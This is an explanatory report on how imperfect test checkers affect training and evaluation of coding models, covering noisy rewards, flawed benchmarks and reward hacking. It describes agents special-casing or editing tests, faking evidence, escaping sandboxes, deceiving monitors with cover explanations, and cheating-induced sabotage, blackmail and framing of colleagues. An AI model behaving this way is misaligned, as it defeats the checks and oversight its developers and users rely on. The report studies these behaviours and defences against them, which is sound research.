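(1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

This difference, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0.7 for one that accepts 10% of bad work and rejects 20% of good work. A checker that decides at random or passes everything has an index of 0, and the model can't learn anything from it. If the index is negative, bad work gets more reward on average than good work, and training makes the model worse.

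*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for GRPO, the training method that compares each attempt with the others at the same task. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad ones by (1 − *a* − *b*)/σ. When half of the attempts are good and the checker is perfect, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 2, because good attempts get +1 and bad ones get −1. If the checker makes both errors 10% of the time, the gap is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so training still favours good attempts, but a fifth less strongly.

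Rad and colleagues conclude that errors slow training but don't change where it ends up, if the index is positive. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative. But their theory assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any bad attempt, and that training can run as long as needed.

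### Why a checker can work on easy tasks and fail on hard ones

Anyone who uses the attempts that pass also needs to know how many of them are good. This depends on *s*, the share of all attempts that are good:

share of passes that are good = *s*(1 − *b*) / [*s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*]

Suppose a checker accepts 2% of bad attempts and never rejects a good one, and a model makes 10,000 attempts at a task. If half of them are good, 5,000 good attempts pass along with 100 bad ones, so 98% of the passes are good. If one in a hundred is good, 100 good attempts pass along with 198 bad ones, so only 34% of the passes are good. The table gives the share of passes that are good for other false-pass rates, again assuming the checker never rejects a good attempt.

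| Attempts that are good | *a* = 0.1% | *a* = 2% | *a* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 98% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 85% | 53% |
| 1% | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 1% |

A checker that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be useless for hard ones. This does the most direct damage in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate the attempts that passed. On the task it solves 1% of the time, two-thirds of the examples it learns from would be wrong.

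Reinforcement learning copes better because it also learns from the failures, but false passes still weaken the signal. On the task with 50% success, a 2% false-pass rate reduces the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect answers by 2%, from 2 to 1.96. On the task with 1% success, the same rate reduces the gap by 43%, from about 10 to 5.8, because the extra passes greatly increase σ, the standard deviation of the rewards.

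False passes can also mislead the people who choose tasks for training. With this checker, a task the model can never solve would still have a pass rate of 2%, about the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

If only 1% of attempts are good, the false-pass rate must be no higher than about 0.11%, or one in 900, for 90% of passes to be good. If reviewers examine *n* bad attempts and the checker rejected all of them, they can be 95% confident only that the false-pass rate is below about 3/*n*. (If the rate were 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no false passes would be about e⁻³, or 5%.) Confirming that the rate is no higher than 0.11% would therefore take about 2,700 bad attempts, all of them rejected. Mutation testing, which plants faults in a program and counts how many the tests detect, takes less work, but it only covers the kinds of fault that the tool can plant.

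### Training with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In a randomly chosen share *p* of the groups, they reversed every test result for every attempt. This reverses the sign of every advantage in those groups, so the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times its correct value. The factor 1 − 2*p* is Youden's index with *a* and *b* both equal to *p*.

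The trained models were then scored on 90 other problems with the correct tests. Training without errors raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was lower by less than 0.01 on average, and with 30% it was lower by about 0.02. From 40%, the score fell much further. Results varied between runs, so the true drop at 20% could be as large as 0.03.

Errors in judging individual attempts did more harm than errors in judging whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of attempts separately, the best score averaged 0.864, against 0.891 when they reversed all the verdicts in 10% of groups. This is probably because many groups contain only failures. Reversing every verdict in such a group produces eight passes, which are still all equal, so the model learns nothing from it. Reversing a single verdict makes a bad program the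 only pass in its group, and GRPO then gives it an advantage of +2.65. Only two runs had individual errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

*Rate or Fate?* implies that more computing power should make up for random errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this with two small models and a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers added false passes and false fails to the rewards and increased the number of attempts per problem. Even with many more attempts, the models trained with these errors did worse than those trained without them. This doesn't refute the theory, which describes where training eventually ends up, but real training runs have to stop at some point.

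The errors of real checkers are also not random. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with model judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. The experiment can't show whether the rate or the kind of error mattered, because the judges differed in both and there was only one run for each. It does show that the choice of judge can lower the score far more than a moderate amount of random error does.

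### Training with wrong answers

Some researchers reported in 2025 that models could learn from entirely wrong answer keys. In one of these studies, Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model on supposedly wrong answers, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark came within 5% of that of a model trained on right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined this result.

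Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the answers marked wrong and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several right answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software hadn't recognised a right answer because it was in a different form. A check of the whole dataset removed 16.4% of it and left 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong. A model trained on these did 8% to 10% worse than one trained on right answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with random numbers as the answer key made the model worse than before.

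A wrong answer in an answer key is more harmful than a random error because it rewards the same wrong result every time the problem comes up in training. Zhu and Kang also tried five improved training methods, some designed to correct for noisy rewards, but none did much better than ordinary GRPO when half of the answers were wrong.

Zhu and Kang then tested mistakes that people had made by accident. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should find the answer. They checked 600 of its examples by hand and had to correct 372 (62%). They trained five models on both versions, and accuracy was 5% to 12% lower with the original examples. Training didn't fail completely even with so many faulty examples, but correcting a few hundred of them was clearly worthwhile.

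### Training with errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checker errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and added different errors to the checker.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
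|---|---|
| Random errors, at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are close but wrong | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero accuracy |

If a checker consistently fails correct answers in a particular format, it delays training, because the model must first learn to avoid that format before it can learn normally. Consistent false passes are worse. When the checker accepted close answers, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 nearly every attempt passed. With no difference between the rewards, training gave the models no signal to become more exact.

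The two keywords had different effects because models learned different habits along with them. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still worked out the sum, but one that learned to mention Python wrote some code and made up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

The checker's error rate at the start didn't predict any of this. Accuracy could collapse even when false passes were very rare at first. Egashira and colleagues also compared a checker that accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right one with a checker that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors but caused a collapse, while the other caused only a plateau.

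An average error rate can be very misleading. Suppose 2% of bad attempts use the same trick, which always passes, and the checker rejects all other bad work. The checker's false-pass rate is 2% and its index is 0.98, which looks excellent. But the false-pass rate for the trick is 100%, so good work never gets a higher reward than the trick. If the model solves the task 1% of the time at the start, the trick is about twice as common as good work, and training could easily favour it.

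### How good are the tests in coding benchmarks?

The tests in coding benchmarks are among the most closely examined checkers in use. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, as in many training tasks, a model must fix a problem that a programmer once fixed, and the project's own tests check the result. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

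The review missed many faulty tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems of the time could solve. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid because of unclear descriptions or overly strict tests. Assuming similar faults in the other unsolved tasks and in those that only one or two systems had solved, they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty.

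OpenAI later found more. Its researchers took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark:

- Narrow tests (35.5%) require details that the task never mentioned. In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
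- Wide tests (18.8%) check for extra features. One original fix had dealt with three bugs together. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The two estimates differ partly because Brand and Denain assumed a task was sound if several systems had solved it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. A pass can therefore mean the model has seen the answer. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

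OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best model score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdraws the recommendation.

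If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these probably had tests that were too easy to pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature. In the agents' review, the share was 4.1%. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

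The audit of SWE-bench Verified provides little evidence about false passes, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and finding false passes requires reviewing work that passed. False passes matter more for training than false failures do, because they reward incorrect work. If a task's tests reject every possible solution, all attempts get the same reward, so the task wastes computing power but doesn't teach the model anything wrong.

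### Would the project accept the code?

METR, which helped to develop MirrorCode, has done this twice. In August 2025, its *Research Update* compared test results with a full review of code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken human programmers 1.3 hours on average. Without seeing the tests, the model passed them in 38% of its attempts, but METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

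Four of those 15 changes passed the tests, but one of the four still got the main function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults, such as code that would be hard to maintain. Faults outside the main function were about as common in the changes that failed the tests, so passing was little evidence of quality in those other respects.

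METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed. That is about a third of the time a person would need for the whole task, so the model had done useful work. METR also notes that both projects have unusually high standards, its agent was basic, and the sample was small.

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. The projects had accepted all 47 fixes years earlier, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them, so expert judgement is a noisy check too.

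METR allowed for this by dividing the models' merge rates by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even so, the merge rates averaged 24 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. All three kinds are false passes if the tests are meant to show that the project can use the code, but only the last two are if the tests are meant to show that it works.

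The comparison was harder on the models than ordinary work would be. A human programmer can revise a rejected change, but each model had only one try. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when METR included only the leading model at each point in time.

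Newer models have since overtaken those in both comparisons. In June 2026 the AI company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped define what they would merge. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest tasks, with 13.4%. This shows that the models of mid-2026 still had difficulty meeting maintainers' standards. It doesn't mean that models had got worse since METR's study, because FrontierCode's tasks were much harder.

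Code can also be useful without being ready to merge. METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source programmers down, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed them up considerably. It adds that the new measurements are unreliable and probably understate the speedup, because some programmers refused to take part or left out some of their work.

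### A company that doubled its output

If AI-written code often had serious faults that tests and reviewers missed, a company that used a lot of it should end up undoing more of its changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for this at a software company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The study covered 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

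The average developer's output rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Yet the share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

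AI may not account for all of the growth. He and colleagues estimate that it multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. They consider the company close to a best case because it was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

These results are compatible with METR's. The company's developers could correct a model's first attempt before anyone merged it, while METR judged the first attempt itself. The age of the project probably matters too, because METR studied long-established projects. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

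The company also changed how it checked the work between 2024 and 2026. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%. Merged changes from the two years are therefore not quite comparable, and fewer people were looking closely enough to notice a fault.

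The share of changes that developers undo is a proxy for quality, and it also gives false passes. Developers undo a change only if someone notices a problem and decides to remove the change rather than repair it, so code that is slow or hard to maintain may stay for years. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also estimate that AI use increased the number of bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. The records don't show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

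## What happens when a model satisfies the check without doing the task?

Reward hacking means earning a high score from a checker without doing the intended task. For example, a program could recognise the lists in the twenty meeting-room tests and print stored answers. A program that passes all twenty tests but miscounts when a meeting runs past midnight contains an honest mistake, which is not reward hacking.

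A better test, such as a new list with a late meeting, exposes the honest mistake, and fixing that mistake makes the program more useful. But if the cheat's author can see the new list, storing one more answer is enough to pass. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model means to cheat.

It can be hard to tell whether a false pass is a cheat or a mistake. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined public data that researchers had used to train an open coding agent. Every attempt in the data had passed its task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the reference fixes, and an AI reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. One of these contained a table of answers matched to the random numbers in the tests, which is clearly a cheat. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 required items, which could be a mistake. A second AI reviewer agreed about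 56 of the 60 but also objected to 32 others, and no person checked either review, so the true share is uncertain.

### Why training makes rare cheats common

A trick that fools the checker works every time, unlike a random error. Suppose a model tries a trick in one attempt out of 1,000, and the trick works on any task. If someone reads 100 attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them uses the trick. But when one of 64 attempts at a task the model can't yet solve uses it, only that attempt passes, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +7.9, compared with +1 for each passing attempt on a task where half the attempts pass.

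The trick then becomes more common, so it appears in more groups at the next step and earns more rewards. The trick also earns rewards on every kind of task, while a real solution to one exercise helps only with similar exercises. So a checker can ruin a model even if its false passes are very rare at first, as Egashira and colleagues saw in their arithmetic experiments.

A leak does harm only if the model finds it. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python problems in which training with leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 points. But more capable models may look for leaks. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, partway through training, reasoned explicitly and without special prompting about what their grader would reward.

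Most cheating on executable checks takes one of these forms:

- **Special-casing known tests.** The program gives the expected answer on inputs it recognises and does something else on the rest.
- **Altering the test or its surroundings.** The agent edits or deletes a failing test, or interferes with software that the test relies on, such as the clock in a speed test.
- **Finding the stored answer.** The agent copies the solution from somewhere the task's builder forgot to clear, such as the project's history.
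- **Faking the evidence.** The agent produces whatever the checker looks for without the work behind it. In one case, an agent had to write a program that diagnoses faulty disks, and its program decided which disks were healthy from their file names.

### How often do models cheat?

Counting cheats normally requires someone to separate them from honest passes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this by making honest passes impossible. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. Any program that passes therefore violates the description. The benchmark has 103 programming-contest problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each comes in two versions, one with a single wrong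 answer in the tests and one with two tests that contradict each other.

The agents could read and edit the tests but had instructions not to change them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one test had a wrong expected answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of contest problems with one wrong expected answer. More capable models generally cheated more. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

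Some of these passes may have been reasonable guesses, since tests in real projects sometimes contain requirements the description leaves out. The instructions weaken this excuse, and it can't explain code that makes one value count as equal to two different ones.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on how often models cheated. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving agents a way to hand the task to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. People who use agents can easily make these changes, but they may stop working after training that rewards cheating, as a later experiment with much stronger prohibitions found.

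More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

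| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar scores is less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, so its scores aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench. When it asked one agent to free up space in a shared file store, the agent deleted a large file that another team was using, which met the goal but didn't fool any test. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

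Some of the strongest models have the lowest cheating scores, so cheating evidently doesn't have to increase with capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where no model was told to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated. When asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder quotes the institute's view that how much a model cheats depends substantially on how developers train it, not just on how capable it is.

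Cheating can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline workspace and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### Does learning to cheat lead to other misconduct?

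Models that learn some cheats can become more likely to try others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training open models on one set of exploits and testing them on exploits they hadn't seen. The GPT-OSS models used more of the new exploits whether or not anyone asked them to cheat, while the Qwen models did so only when asked.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examines whether learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. The researchers told a model about some cheats, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its trainers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded.

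The researchers greatly reduced the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. They call this inoculation prompting, and the version in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The usual explanation is that cheating then no longer breaks a rule, so the model doesn't learn to break rules in general. The model still cheats, and may learn to do so faster. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) lists two other measures that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training.

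Attempts to repeat the result with open models have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes training four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to cheat, but this did not consistently lead to other bad behavior. One of the most affected models framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of one test, but behaved badly in at most 5.5% of trials on three other measures. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

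Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on a wider range of coding tasks and let them discover the cheats on their own. Both models cheated often but showed almost no other misconduct. The researchers then told a model during training that cheating was a clear sign of a "broken, misaligned model". Cheating fell briefly, then returned, but the misconduct still didn't spread beyond cheating. This counts against the idea that disobeying an instruction is enough to cause wider misconduct. Perhaps telling a model about the cheats beforehand makes it more likely to connect them with bad behaviour, but the models and tasks also differed from Anthropic's.

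In September 2026, Jose and Stastny did find that cheating clearly spread to other bad behaviour. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 problems with wrong tests and told it about the available cheats. Models that learned to cheat were more willing to frame a colleague or to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat with inoculation prompting behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers also tried to achieve the same effect in advance by training the model on 56,000 documents that described reward hacking favourably. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, but after it learned to cheat it behaved worse than models that hadn't read the documents. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave after further training.

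Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports the most severe results. Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of its own environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its workspace, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment used real training tasks but concentrated on faulty ones, so it shows what cheating can lead to when nobody filters the tasks.

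These studies show that the spread can happen and that it depends on details nobody fully understands. A clean test result doesn't rule it out. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), misalignment can remain hidden behind "contextual triggers" after common interventions.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated while the record was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Telling agents that passing work would be accepted may have made cheating seem permitted, but the experiments with labels changed only the label.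 Teams whose agents share notes, as the agents that wrote the C compiler did, should therefore probably delete rejected cheats from the record as well as mark them.

### Which remedies work, and what gets past them?

Held-out tests are the most direct defence against special-casing. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Read-only access restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still special-case the tests they read. A team can show agents some tests and hold out the rest, as MirrorCode does. In training, however, held-out tests still determine the reward, so a model can gradually learn behaviour that the tests don't catch, even if it never sees them.

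The harness protects the checker from interference by copying only the agent's finished work into a separate workspace and running the tests there. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, combined this isolation with a cycle in which one AI agent looks for a way to cheat and another repairs the checker, repeated up to 15 times. They used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the repairs and then instructed stronger models to cheat. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 command-line tasks.

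| | Original | Isolated | Isolated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats that succeeded, with no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheats that succeeded, using known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheats that succeeded, with the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation accounted for most of the protection against known exploits but provided almost none against an agent that could read the checker's code. Repairs helped against that agent because each one exposed the next weakness. On one task, the attacker first replaced the real tests, then disabled a function the tests used to compare results, and later skipped tests or ended the run early. A single round of repairs based on up to 15 successful attacks left at least 18.6% of the unaided cheats working.

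Repairs can also make a checker reject good work. Zeng and colleagues therefore reviewed each repair, reran known honest solutions and had a fresh agent solve the task. Without these precautions, only 71.2% of ordinary attempts passed. The method needs many extra model runs for every task, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether models trained on the repaired tasks cheat less.

If a separate author writes the tests, an agent can't tailor them to its own solution. None of these experiments isolates that benefit, but Rajan shows one drawback. When an AI model wrote new tests to block known cheats, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. A team therefore has to run every new test on a reference solution, which it may not have. Two authors can also overlook the same case, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

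A different kind of checker can catch what the tests miss. Rajan's audit ran each passing solution alongside the reference solution on new inputs, then had a model judge whether any difference mattered. The model calls cost about $46 for the main dataset, cheap enough for routine use. But a model's judgment can't replace running the code. A model judged that 42 new tests, all of which accepted the correct solution, would each stop a particular cheat, but 16 didn't. The audit also needs a reference solution and finds only differences that the chosen inputs reveal.

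Reading transcripts can reveal cheating that leaves no trace in the final result, and AI monitors can read millions of them. On ImpossibleBench, monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Some agents explained the change that let them pass as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to tasks so that cheating can be detected automatically, without a judge, but this only works when the agent uses one of those loopholes.

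Transcripts also don't always show what a model is doing. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, while Kimi K2.5 never announced it. Golechha and colleagues found that penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour led it to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest solution. Using the reasoning to set rewards could make this worse, because a model might learn to leave its plans out of the reasoning but still carry them out. Anthropic therefore tries not to train on this reasoning, but found that some of its runs had done so by accident.

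Developers can also repair faulty tasks between training runs. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was adding piles of disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty, and was writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the system. It also flagged over 10% of the environments for cheating, broken tasks or other faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

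Checking and repairing tasks takes considerable work, even for a small set. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had stopped recommending, spent 404 engineer-hours on a new version and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. At that rate, 10,000 training tasks would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of one engineer's work. Rajan had a model try once to get a wrong solution past the tests for each of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and it succeeded on 23.

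## Can research and other open-ended work be given checks?

When engineers repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they could compare each task's tests with a fix that a programmer had already written. Open-ended work rarely comes with a finished solution. Suppose a county asks a researcher how to make its roads safer. Nobody has the answer, and two good researchers might give different ones. There are still four ways to check at least part of the work:

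- The researcher can pick a measurable sub-problem, such as predicting which junctions will have the most accidents, and compare the predictions with last year's records.
- Experts can list requirements that any sound study must meet, such as allowing for how busy each road is.
- If another team has finished a similar study but not published it, its members can compare the new findings with their own.
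- The county can follow the advice and count accidents three years later.

Researchers have tried all four on AI models, mostly with AI research as the open-ended work.

### Choosing a measurable sub-problem

Alignment research aims to make AI models behave as their developers intend. Some parts of it, such as finding out whether a model has information that its answers leave out, have no agreed test. But researchers have published benchmarks for many well-known failures, including deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

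In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten such failures in small open models. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, write a short paper describing a new training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and receive a score.

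Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The harness then combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), so an agent had to improve every benchmark to get any credit. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be 0.

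The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten of these benchmarks.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method for comparison with the agents' methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers. The setup favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as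 a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

Much of the work of making these failures measurable came before the agents started. The benchmarks draw on about 30 earlier publications. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark. They kept a benchmark only if its answer key was right, its questions brought out the intended behaviour, it differed from the others and it ran within about half an hour. They also had to find models that did badly enough to leave room for improvement, but not so badly that they might lack the ability. They needed a variety of benchmarks because, when agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

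The scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but its check on following instructions was still weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 test prompts, the program couldn't distinguish a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance, so it passed all ten. Halving the smallest fall it could detect would take about four times as many prompts.

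In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit, so the comparison probably makes its method look better than it is.

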